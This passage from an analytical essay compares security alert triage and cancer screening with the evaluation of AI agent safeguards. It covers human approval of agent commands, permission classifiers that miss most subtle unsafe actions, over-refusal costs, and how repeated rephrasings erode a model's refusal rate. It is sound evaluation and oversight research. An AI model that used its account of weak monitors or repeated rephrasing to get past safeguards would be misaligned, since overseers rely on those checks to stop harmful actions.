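The comparison has limits because an analyst can dismiss a benign trigger in seconds without interrupting the activity, but an agent that refuses a dual-use request stops the user's work. The analyst can also phone the department that ran the scan, while the agent often has only the user's word.

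### Do false positives trouble analysts?

Two interview studies seem to conflict on whether false positives are a major problem. Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 analysts and managers, and 15 said that false positives were not a major issue. The title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) comes from an analyst who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them. In their survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed.

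Alahmadi and colleagues set out to explain the earlier result by asking 21 practitioners at seven centres what they meant by a false positive. Some distinguished false alarms from benign triggers. One described rules that detect outdated versions of Java. These rules are always right, but many companies run old versions, so the rules produce many alerts that nobody acts on. Poorly written rules, by contrast, cause false alarms. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

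Someone who uses "false positive" only for alerts from faulty rules can spend most of the day on benign triggers and still truthfully say that false positives are not a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. The Illinois data fit this explanation, since benign triggers were the largest category there, but one analyst's estimate is weak evidence for a figure as high as 99%.

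The work of suppressing false positives probably explains some of the disagreement too. Everyone Kokulu and colleagues interviewed corrected false positives by hand as they came up, and this constant work may have made the problem seem minor. One manager described what amounts to a move along the ROC curve, offering to eliminate every false positive but warning, "I am going to miss some of the true positives."

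The two groups also worked in different settings. Thirteen of the 18 people in the earlier study worked for their own organisation's centre. Five of the seven centres in the later study monitored outside customers, including the one where the "99%" analyst worked. Outside firms often know less about the networks they watch. Some of their staff also said that analysts report doubtful alarms because a missed attack can make the firm look incompetent or lead to a fine. Developers who are judged only on how many harmful requests their models carry out have a similar incentive to make those models refuse too much.

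Both papers discuss the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A $1.6 million detection system found the malware and raised an alarm. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the main centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had also switched off the feature that deletes malware automatically. The case shows that a detector can produce a true positive without preventing any harm. It is not firm evidence of alert fatigue, because Alahmadi and colleagues suggest only that the security team may have distrusted the alarm, and Kokulu and colleagues say that the reasons for the inaction are unknown.

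### How exclusions accumulate

Analysts often quieten a noisy detection rule by adding an exclusion, which stops it from raising alerts in a particular circumstance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced exclusions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. One of these rules raises an alert when somebody deletes certain scheduled tasks, including those of the antivirus program Windows Defender. Upgrading Defender deletes and recreates its tasks, so a maintainer excluded deletions made by a computer's own system account. The change was sensible, but the rule doesn't specify when anyone should reconsider it.

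Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. Among rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up with more exclusions than they started with and 37 with fewer. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people usually review a rule when it raises alerts, and an exclusion removes the alerts that might have prompted a review. They also tested whether maintainers took more care when a rule was the only one covering a type of attack. Exclusions on those rules lasted about as long as the others (p = 0.49), but there were only 71, too few to detect a modest difference.

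An attacker with no special privileges could exploit about 64% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location just by choosing the right filename. A centre that tracked only its number of alerts would count each of these exclusions as an improvement.

The reason for an exclusion may still hold years later, so the 87% doesn't mean that most exclusions are mistakes. The study also covers a shared rule collection, and individual centres may review their own exclusions more often. Its software for spotting new exclusions was fairly reliable, as 83% of the changes in a sample that one author checked by hand were real.

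### Experiments on detection by people

Interviews and logs can't establish that false alarms cause people to miss attacks. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced a platform for testing security analysts, cites research showing that human operators perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. It adds that few quantitative experiments have tested this in security work.

*SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes one such experiment, in which 63 small groups of master's students spent 50 minutes looking for attacks in alerts based on real traffic from a university network. Some groups saw the alerts from the monitoring software's default rules. The others saw alerts from the same traffic with 14% of the rules switched off, all of which covered activity the university didn't need to monitor, such as the use of chat programs. The researchers inserted two attacks into the traffic, one that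 set off many high-priority alerts and one that set off a single alert.

Removing the irrelevant alerts roughly tripled the odds that groups would report the quiet attack (p = 0.03) but made no detectable difference to whether they reported the loud one (p = 0.36). Irrelevant alerts may matter most when an attack leaves little evidence, though the comparison covers only one attack of each kind.

The groups with fewer alerts also submitted more reports overall (89 compared with 73), so they may have been readier to report anything suspicious. But a higher share of their reports described an inserted attack (33% compared with 26%), which suggests that willingness to report wasn't the whole explanation. The students knew that there would be at least one attack and lost nothing by reporting false ones. A 50-minute session can't reproduce the situation of an analyst who has seen few or no real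 attacks for months.

Professionals can judge alarms well when they have time. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases built from real alarms at their own centre. The analysts correctly decided whether the alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. If a centre turns its analysts' decisions into exclusions, an analyst who rightly dismisses an alarm for the wrong reason could write an exclusion that suppresses the wrong alarms.

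### Ranking alerts

A centre can also keep all its alerts but change the order in which people read them. In *risk-based alerting*, software scores each alert partly by what else is happening on the same machine. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data might each be harmless, but all three on one computer in one day suggest an infection.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this on eight sets of labelled alerts. Their score combined an alert's severity with the number and variety of other alerts close to it in time, and with how rare and irregular that type of alert was. They set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven, to avoid tuning the method to the data used to test it. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity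 alone.

In the dataset with the lowest base rate, 44 of 9,186 alerts came from an attack. The method put 43 of them in the top tenth of the list, while sorting by severity put about 29 there. The method's ranking is excellent, but someone reading the top tenth would still see about 20 false alerts for every true one.

The best version of the method also involves a delay, because it uses alerts from the half hour before and after an event. With earlier alerts only, the average area fell to 0.75, barely better than severity. The lower figure is more relevant to agents, since a person approving a command has to decide before seeing what the agent does next. Uetz and colleagues didn't test the ranking with analysts, so its effect on fatigue is an inference. Seven of the eight datasets also came from simulated networks.

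### People who approve an agent's actions

A programmer who supervises a coding agent does work similar to a Tier 1 analyst's, but in the middle of other tasks. When Claude Code runs with manual approval, it shows the user a proposed command and waits for permission. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts and suggests that many click through by reflex.

An approval rate, like a refusal rate, is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests are bad. If one command in 1,000 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which indicates that they examine some things closely. But a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command, so some of the gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands would exist even if users read both with equal care.

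The August 2026 experiment provides better evidence because people judged the same planted dangerous commands as Anthropic's permission classifier, which blocked 89% of them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. They knew they were taking part in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

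| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like alert fatigue but could have other causes. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts might have been people who worked quickly and carelessly from the start.

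Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we also can't tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve everything. Suppose they rejected 3% of harmless commands early on, the same as users in general. If that figure stayed at 3%, they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones by the end, with a Youden's J of 0.02. If it fell to about 0.5%, then under the normal model they could still tell them apart as well as before and had only become more willing to approve. Both are equally bad for safety, but clearer prompts might help with the first problem and fewer prompts with the second.

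Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it used the study to support making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. People protecting their own code would probably be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful too. The gap would remain even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, because they would still miss about six in ten.

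Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. A few of these rules allow any command. Far more allow any code written in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because that code can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

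These allow-rules resemble the exclusions in SigmaHQ. Once a user adds a rule, they no longer see the prompts that might show it is too broad. Anthropic doesn't report how often people withdraw their rules, so it is unclear whether the rules last as long as exclusions do. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules until the user leaves it.

### Multiplying the detector's rate by the reviewer's

If a flag automatically blocks an action, the share of harmful actions stopped is the detector's TPR. If a flag only asks a person to decide, a harmful action is stopped when the detector flags it and the person then rejects it:

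system TPR = *f* × *c*

Here *f* is the share of harmful actions that the detector flags, and *c* is the share of those flagged actions that the reviewer stops.

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier flagged 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers rejected 137 of those 937, or 14.6%. If the classifier had asked the testers to confirm each block, and they had behaved the same way, the two together would have stopped only 13% of the dangerous commands, instead of the 89% the classifier flagged. People who saw only the flagged commands would see far fewer prompts, though, and might look at each one more carefully. The catch rate *c* therefore has to be measured in the system where people will do the reviewing.

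Because *c* can fall as false alarms increase, a more sensitive detector can make the whole system less safe. Suppose an agent has carried out 1,000 harmless actions and then attempts a harmful one. A sensitive detector flags 99% of harmful actions and 8% of harmless ones, so the reviewer has already seen about 80 false alarms. A selective detector flags 85% and 0.4%, so the reviewer has seen about four. Using the testers' catch rates as a rough guide:

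| Detector | False alarms so far | *f* | *c* | System TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 80 | 99% | 5% | 5% |
| Selective | 4 | 85% | 17% | 14% |

The system with the selective detector stops nearly three times as many harmful actions, even though the detector itself misses 15 times as many. Replacing that detector with a perfect one would help only if the reviewer's catch rate stayed above 14.5%. This example assumes that false alarms from a detector tire people as much as the routine prompts in Anthropic's study did, which nobody has tested directly.

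The reviewer also changes the system's false positive rate, which becomes the share of legitimate actions that the detector flags multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer rejects. If the detector flags 8% of legitimate actions and the reviewer rejects 3% of those, the system stops only 0.24% of legitimate actions. But the user still has to answer a prompt for one legitimate action in every 12 or 13. A score that ignored those interruptions would make the sensitive detector appear to raise almost no false alarms.

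An organisation can estimate *c* by planting fake dangerous commands among real prompts, as Anthropic did with its testers. *SAIBERSOC* proposes a similar test for security centres, in which simulated attacks are inserted among an analyst's ordinary alerts. The tests need to come at random points, including late in long sessions, because a catch rate measured on the first few prompts of the day would overstate the protection the reviewer provides.

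## How medicine evaluates screening tests

Doctors who screen healthy people for cancer also search a large group for a few cases, and may not learn for years which results were wrong. They don't judge a screening programme by how many people test positive, because lowering a blood test's cutoff produces more positives without necessarily improving anyone's health.

GRAIL's Galleri test checks a blood sample for DNA from many types of cancer. England's National Health Service tried it in a large trial, NHS-Galleri. NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?* gives the positive rate as 0.91%, but an excellent test and a useless one could both have that rate. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) gives more informative counts. Of 1,801 positive results, 937 led to a cancer diagnosis and 864 were false alarms. The test detected only 30.7% of cancers,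 so it missed about 2,100.

### The same test on easy and hard cases

In 1978, the doctors David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein explained why diagnostic tests often did well in their first studies and badly in later ones. The first studies tended to compare people who were obviously ill with people who were obviously healthy. One of their examples was a blood test for CEA, a protein that colon tumours can release. The test looked excellent in patients with advanced cancer, but much worse once researchers included patients with small tumours and people with other diseases. When a test's measured accuracy changes with the mix of cases, this is called the *spectrum effect*.

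Galleri's accuracy varies in the same way. In the NHS trial, it detected 54.7% of cancers of 12 selected types but 30.7% of all cancers, according to ecancer's *ASCO 2026* (2026). Among people whose doctors had referred them because of symptoms, it detected about 66% of cancers, but its false positive rate was 1.6% instead of 0.45%. Tumours that cause symptoms are probably larger and release more DNA, and people with symptoms but no cancer often have another illness.

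The spectrum effect also helps explain why one permission classifier has two very different miss rates. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, while Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions in AmPermBench. A higher threshold for blocking can't alone explain the difference, because it would also have lowered the FPR, which was 0.4% on Anthropic's ordinary actions and 19.8% on AmPermBench. Under the normal model, discriminability (*d′*) was about 3.6 on Anthropic's data and about zero on AmPermBench.

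Someone had noticed every one of Anthropic's 52 bad actions, so many of them were probably blatant, while in AmPermBench the names of a permitted job and a forbidden one could differ by a single letter. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of blatant violations and 85% of subtle ones. It would miss about 17% of all violations in a test where 9% are subtle, and about 81% in a test where 95% are subtle.

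The mix of cases is only part of the explanation. Many of the AmPermBench actions never reached the classifier, and some of the rules it failed to enforce weren't in the user's request.

Miss rates are more useful when testers report them separately for each type of case, because operators can then weight them to match their own users. With the illustrative rates above, an operator who expects 30% of violations to be subtle should plan for a miss rate of about 33%.

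### Checking only the positives

Confirming a cancer diagnosis may require surgery, which doctors won't perform on someone with a normal test result. In 1983, the statistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes analysed the error this causes, known as *verification bias*. If doctors mostly check people who test positive, they rarely discover the ill people who tested negative, so the test's true positive rate (TPR) looks too high.

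The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) avoided this problem by following all its participants through national health records. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reports that one screening method found 212 cancers. Doctors diagnosed another 41 within a year of a negative result, so the method caught about 84%. A second method, which used ultrasound alone, found 164 and missed 63, so it caught about 72%. If the researchers had followed up only the women with abnormal results, neither method would have appeared to miss any cancers.

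A company that reviews only its agent's blocked actions makes this mistake. It can learn how many blocks were wrong, but not how many bad actions went through. Begg and Greenes developed a correction for cases where the decision to check depends only on the test result. To apply it, the company also reviews a random sample of the allowed actions, then scales up what it finds in each group to that group's full size.

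Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and the classifier blocks 400. Reviewers check all 400 and find that 80 were bad. They also check 1,000 of the 99,600 allowed actions and find one bad one, which suggests about 100 misses in total. The estimated TPR is then 80 out of 180, or 44%. But because the estimate of misses is based on a single bad action, its 95% confidence interval runs from about three to about 550, which puts the TPR between 13% and 97%.

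Reviewers can narrow this range without reading everything by sampling more of the actions the classifier scored as somewhat suspicious. They must record each action's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. This correction doesn't work if they rely on complaints, because people complain only about the mistakes they notice.

### A sensitive test, then a specific one

Screening programmes often use two tests in sequence. The first should be cheap and sensitive, since cases it misses never reach the second. The second should be specific, to remove most false alarms before anyone has surgery. If the tests' errors are independent, their TPRs multiply, and so do their FPRs. A first test with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, followed by a second with 90% and 2%, gives a combined TPR of 85.5% and an FPR of 0.2%. Auto mode's two stages follow the same principle.

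The more successful method in UKCTOCS began with a yearly blood test for CA125, a protein that ovarian tumours can release. Software compared each woman's level with her own earlier results and sorted the women into three risk groups. Women at normal risk came back a year later, and those at intermediate risk had another blood test after three months. Those at elevated risk had another blood test and an ultrasound scan within six weeks, so nobody went straight from a single blood test to surgery.

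An agent can treat an unclear request similarly, by looking something up or asking the user before it decides to refuse.

The second test can also miss a cancer that the first correctly flagged. Menon and colleagues cite modelling which suggests that most early aggressive tumours are 0.4 to 1.3 cm across and hard to see reliably on a scan. They conclude that doctors could have intervened sooner when a woman's CA125 was rising but her scan looked normal. For an agent, a second check that accepts any plausible explanation has a similar weakness, because it will clear attackers who supply one along with many innocent users.

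### Overdiagnosis

Screening can find a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Doctors call this *overdiagnosis*. Unlike with a false positive, a biopsy confirms the cancer, but the patient gains nothing from treatment.

Researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing groups of people. Menon and colleagues discuss four early trials of lung cancer screening in which the screened groups had more early cancers and more cancers in total, but no fewer late ones. Many of the extra cancers were slow-growing and probably harmless. In UKCTOCS, by contrast, about 1% of women developed ovarian cancer with or without screening, so overdiagnosis doesn't explain its results.

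The question is still open for Galleri. Doctors diagnosed about 7% more cancers in the group that had the test than in the control group (3,637 versus 3,400). Some of the extra 237 may be cancers that will appear in the control group later, and others might never have caused trouble.

An agent's safeguards can also overdiagnose. A classifier may correctly block the unauthorised deletion of a branch that nobody wanted, or a model may refuse a forbidden chemistry question from a teenager who would have done nothing with the answer. Both count as true positives, but neither prevents harm. A provider that reports "attacks blocked" therefore overstates the harm it has prevented, perhaps greatly. If blocks rise and damaging incidents don't fall, overdiagnosis is one likely reason.

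### Decision curves and net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced *decision curve analysis* in 2006 to work out whether using a test does more good than harm. They start by asking how likely a disease would have to be before a person would just choose to act. A man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not at any lower risk, is treating one missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessary biopsies. If *k* is this threshold risk, TP the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and *n* the number of cases, then

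net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *k*/(1 − *k*)

The fraction *k*/(1 − *k*) converts false positives into the same units as true positives. In the earlier cost formula, it equals *F*/*M*, the cost of a false refusal divided by the cost of a miss.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. It refuses 16 of the harmful requests and 49 of the 980 legitimate ones. The table compares the agent with two strategies that need no judgement. The figures are net benefit per 1,000 requests, so a value of 10 is as good as refusing ten harmful requests and no legitimate ones.

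| Threshold risk *k* | False refusals equal to one miss | Refuse none | Refuse all | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 0 | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 10.1 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | −88.9 | 10.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | −960 | −33 |

The agent is the best choice in the two middle rows, and it beats both alternatives whenever *k* is between 0.43% and 24.6%. The upper limit is its positive predictive value (16 of its 65 refusals are correct), and the lower limit is the share of allowed requests that are harmful (4 of 935). Someone whose threshold for refusing is above 24.6% should prefer to allow every request, and someone whose threshold is below 0.43% should prefer to refuse every request.

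The agent's refusal rate is 6.5%, the same as if it had refused 65 of the 1,000 requests at random. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit of an agent that refused at random would be about −5.8, so its users would be better off if it never refused.

A decision curve plots net benefit against *k*, which lets each operator read off the result for their own threshold. Net benefit also depends on the base rate, so a developer who has tested an agent on a half-harmful benchmark must first convert the results to the expected traffic:

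net benefit = *p* × TPR − (1 − *p*) × FPR × *k*/(1 − *k*)

The formula assumes that a true positive helps the patient. If doctors would investigate anyone with at least a 5% risk of cancer, Galleri's 937 correct results and 864 false alarms have the same net benefit as about 890 correct results with no false alarms. That is better than testing nobody, as long as finding the cancers does help. To learn whether it does, researchers need to compare what happens to people with and without the test.

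### Earlier detection without fewer deaths

UKCTOCS, an ovarian cancer screening trial, randomly assigned 202,638 women aged 50 to 74 to yearly blood tests with follow-up scans, yearly ultrasound, or no screening. After a median of 16 years, the blood-test group had 47.2% more stage I cancers than the unscreened group and 24.5% fewer cancers at stage IV, the most advanced stage. But 296 of the 50,625 women in the blood-test group had died of ovarian cancer (58 per 10,000), compared with 619 of the 101,314 unscreened women (61 per 10,000), a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.58). Ultrasound alone did not significantly change the stage of the cancers or the number of deaths.

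Earlier results had looked more hopeful. In *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial*, Jacobs, Menon and colleagues (2016) estimated that the blood-test method reduced deaths by 15% after 11 years, though this wasn't statistically significant. When they excluded women who probably had cancer before screening began, the reduction was 20% and the difference between the groups was significant. *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women* projected the 11-year data over a lifetime and got promising results, but warned that the long-term effect was very uncertain. After five more years of follow-up, the estimated benefit fell to about 4%, with a confidence interval that included no benefit.

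Menon and colleagues suggest that the cancers found earlier were aggressive, and that treatment at the time couldn't cure them even at an early stage. Among women with stage I cancer, 14.8% of those in the blood-test group died of it, compared with 9.4% in the unscreened group. The total number of stage III and IV cancers also fell by only about 10%. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis of breast cancer trials in which screening saved no lives when advanced cancers fell by less than 10%, but reduced breast cancer deaths by an average of 28% when advanced cancers fell by at least 20%.

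The NHS-Galleri trial of a cancer blood test enrolled about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77. All of them gave blood once a year for three years, but only half had their samples tested. The researchers hoped the tested group would have 20% fewer stage III and IV diagnoses across 12 selected cancers. LabMedica reports that it had 3% more, with a confidence interval from 8% fewer to 14% more. Vennells (2026) confirms in *First papers published in major NHS cancer blood test trial* that the trial missed its main goal.

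Several of the other results favoured the test. Screening found 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group, and emergency diagnoses fell by 25%. Stage IV diagnoses among the 12 cancers fell by 14%, although this was not statistically significant (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test*). Some cancers may have been found at stage III instead of stage IV, which could help patients without changing the combined total. But in UKCTOCS, stage IV cancers fell by more than 14% and deaths still didn't fall significantly.

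The researchers have not yet reported whether the test reduces deaths. McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* explains that a trial designed to measure deaths would take at least a decade, by which time the technology might be out of date. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* calls using cancer stage as the main measure unprecedented and questions how to interpret it.

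Experts disagree about what to do in the meantime. An editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the main results, gave an "unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for the whole population. In the same month, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 10–0 that the test was safe, 6–4 that it was effective, and 7–2 that its benefits outweighed its risks, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). One adviser changed their vote twice.

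Lung cancer screening has stronger evidence. The US National Lung Screening Trial, published in 2011, assigned about 53,000 heavy smokers and former smokers to three yearly CT scans or chest X-rays. The CT group had 20% fewer deaths from lung cancer, even though 24% of the CT scans were positive and 96% of those positives were false alarms. Galleri's positive results are correct far more often, about half the time, but nobody has shown that it saves lives. The CT scans saved lives despite their false alarms partly because most false alarms led to another scan rather than surgery, and because surgery can cure early lung cancer.

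### What an outcome trial of agent safeguards would measure

An equivalent trial for agents would randomly assign users, or whole companies, to different safeguards and measure the damage that followed. For a coding agent, the damage might include lost files, leaked data and hours spent on repairs. The researchers would also need to record finished tasks and the time users spent answering questions. The number of refusals or blocks would help explain the results but wouldn't be the main measure.

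UKCTOCS compared women by the group they were assigned to, even if they skipped their screening. A trial of agent safeguards should likewise keep users who turn the safeguard off in their original group, because a safeguard that annoys people into disabling it gives them little protection. The UKCTOCS committee that decided which women had died of ovarian cancer also didn't know who had received screening. People who judge whether an agent caused harm should work from records that don't show which safeguard was running.

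The rarer the harm, the larger the trial must be. If one session in 10,000 causes serious damage, a trial needs about 470,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% reduction in that rate. A large provider could collect that many quickly, although it would need more if each user contributed many sessions. If the harm occurs once in ten million sessions, each group needs about 470 million sessions. Trials are therefore realistic for deleted branches and leaked customer records, but not for help with biological weapons, where a control group without safeguards would also be unethical.

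For the rarest harms, developers will have to rely on intermediate measures, such as how often attacks succeed in tests. These resemble cancer stage, which is easier to measure than deaths but sometimes predicts them poorly. The breast cancer trials gave doctors a rough idea of how much the rate of advanced cancer must fall before deaths fall too. Developers could use trials of common accidents to learn how much an agent's misses must fall before the damage falls, though the answer might not apply to deliberate attacks.

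Existing studies provide only partial evidence. AmPermBench compared outcomes with and without auto mode, but on artificial tasks. Anthropic's August comparison of auto mode with manual approval used real sessions, but only ones that the company's safety systems had already flagged.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Unlike tumours, attackers learn how a screening test works and change their behaviour to avoid it. They also benefit from repetition, whereas in medicine it helps the screener. Women in UKCTOCS had a median of eight yearly screens, and each one gave doctors another chance to find a cancer they had missed. Each new attempt gives a malicious user another chance to get past the model, and one success may be enough. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and each rephrasing has an independent chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance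 of at least one success. A true positive rate measured on single requests can therefore greatly overstate the protection against a persistent person.

UKCTOCS also suggests a partial remedy. Its software looked for a rise in each woman's CA125 level, and Menon and colleagues report that this detects cancer earlier and with greater sensitivity than applying one cutoff to everyone. A provider can similarly look at the pattern of an account's requests instead of judging each one alone. However, an attacker, unlike a patient, has a reason to evade detection and can do so by opening several accounts.

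Intent is also less stable than a disease, because a user may not have decided what to do with an answer, or may change their mind after seeing it. A biopsy can usually establish whether a person has cancer, but no test can establish a user's intent. Medicine's methods work better when a request's scope is ambiguous than when its purpose is, because a reviewer can often ask an honest user afterwards what the agent was allowed to do.

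Medical studies can usually treat patients as separate cases, but one actor may send an agent thousands of requests. If a single attacker wrote 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a log, the TPR mostly reflects how the system handles that attacker's style. False refusals can likewise fall mostly on a few users, such as security testers.

Finally, the person who takes a screening test usually bears most of its risks and receives most of its benefits, but screening may also affect people who weren't tested. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (2026) compared English regions that took part in the NHS-Galleri trial with those that didn't, using almost 1.9 million referrals for suspected cancer. In the first six months of the trial, the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for an answer rose by 3.4 percentage points in the participating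 regions relative to the others. The difference was no longer significant after the first year, and the study can't prove that the trial caused the increase. But extra demand for scans and specialists could have delayed answers for patients who had never taken the test.

With agents, harm to other people is often the main concern. Helping a thief harms the victim, and refusing an honest security tester wastes the tester's time and may leave the tester's customers exposed to attack. A patient can choose their own threshold for a biopsy, but an agent's user can't fairly choose the threshold for everyone its actions might affect. The operator has to set *k* for people who never agreed to it, and should count their losses as well as the user's.

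## A scoring scheme worked through with numbers

Few developers can run an outcome trial before releasing an agent, so most must choose between versions using test results. A refusal rate is too coarse for that choice, but the same tests can produce a better score. The tester labels the requests, records how each run ended, grades the harm and the lost usefulness separately, and weights both using a range of base rates and a range of judgments about how much each kind of error matters.

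### From test runs to a cost

Several people should label each request as malicious, ambiguous or legitimate, because experts often disagree. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), specialists rated requests on five properties, including how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing. The specialists sometimes disagreed, for instance on how much expertise a task required, and the paper recommends collecting several labels and combining them. Testers should also keep the individual votes and calculate the score under both strict and lenient labels. In *RefusalBench*, the choice of labels alone moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from eighth place to first.

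A split vote among labellers shows that the policy on a request is unclear, not how many senders mean harm. Four of ten labellers might call a request malicious when only one in a thousand senders means harm.

The tester then records each run as refused, asked, partly done or done. If the agent asks a question, a simulated user should answer it so the run can continue. The record should include both the question and the final result.

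Grades should be based on the final state of the files, accounts and messages, with a separate grade for harm. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, point out that two agents can finish the same task, one using a tool limited to a single folder and the other using a tool that reaches the whole account. A score based on refusing or complying treats both agents alike. Li and Zhao propose reporting separately whether the agent did the job, stayed within its authority and resisted hostile instructions.

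*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) scores harm from 0 to 100 based on what the agent did, including how reversible the damage is, and gives 50 for partly harmful behaviour. Graders should check what a score means before using it as a share of the damage. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* notes that AgentHarm can give less than a full score to a run that appears to have succeeded, so a score of 0.9 may mean that all of the harm occurred.

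If a false refusal costs 1, the remaining quantities are:

- *p*, the base rate of malicious requests
- *M*, the cost of the full harm from one malicious request
- *h*, the average harm on malicious requests, as a share of the full harm
- *l*, the average loss on legitimate requests, not counting questions
- *a*, the share of legitimate requests on which the agent asks a question, and *c*, the cost of each question

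cost per request = *p* × *M* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (*l* + *a* × *c*)

When the agent never asks and either refuses or completes every run, this is the expected-cost formula from ROC analysis. The loss on a legitimate request can be more than 1, for example if the agent deletes a colleague's work. For requests with an ambiguous scope, the same formula applies to actions, with unauthorised actions in place of malicious requests.

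### Three agents compared

Suppose three agents each receive 10,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious. Agent R misses 1% of the malicious requests and refuses 20% of the legitimate ones. Agent D misses 10% and refuses 1%. Agent Q misses 5%, refuses 1%, and asks a question in another 10% of legitimate cases. Each question carries a penalty of 0.1.

| | Agent R | Agent D | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|
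| Malicious requests missed | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 1,998 | 100 | 100 |
| Questions to legitimate users | 0 | 0 | 999 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 | 2,008 | 200 | 250 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | 2,098 | 1,100 | 700 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 | 2,998 | 10,100 | 5,200 |

Choosing Q over D prevents 0.5 misses but adds about 100 units of penalty for questions, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for a miss is more than about 200. Choosing R over Q prevents another 0.4 misses but adds about 1,800 units, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a miss is more than about 4,500.

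A test with only malicious requests would rank R first whatever the penalties. In real traffic, R would refuse 20% of requests, while D and Q would each refuse 1.1% (assuming Q refuses the malicious requests it stops). The refusal rate therefore can't distinguish D from Q, though one misses twice as many malicious requests as the other.

The best choice also depends on the base rate:

| Share of requests that are malicious | D is best if a miss costs less than | R is best if a miss costs more than |
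|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 4,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 450,000 |

All three rows follow from one quantity, *M* × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the penalty for a miss multiplied by the odds that a request is malicious. D is best when this is below 0.2, Q when it is between 0.2 and 4.5, and R when it is above 4.5.

Agent Q's advantage depends on how much its questions bother people. If a tester counted each question as a refusal, with a penalty of 1, Q would be best only when the penalty for a miss was between about 2,000 and 2,250. Alert fatigue could also raise Q's miss rate, so tests of Q should include the people who answer its questions.

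### Adding partial completions

Now suppose that R refuses some malicious requests only after it has started work. In 10% of malicious cases it carries out part of the task before it stops, and causes 30% of the full harm. Its average harm is then

*h* = 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.04

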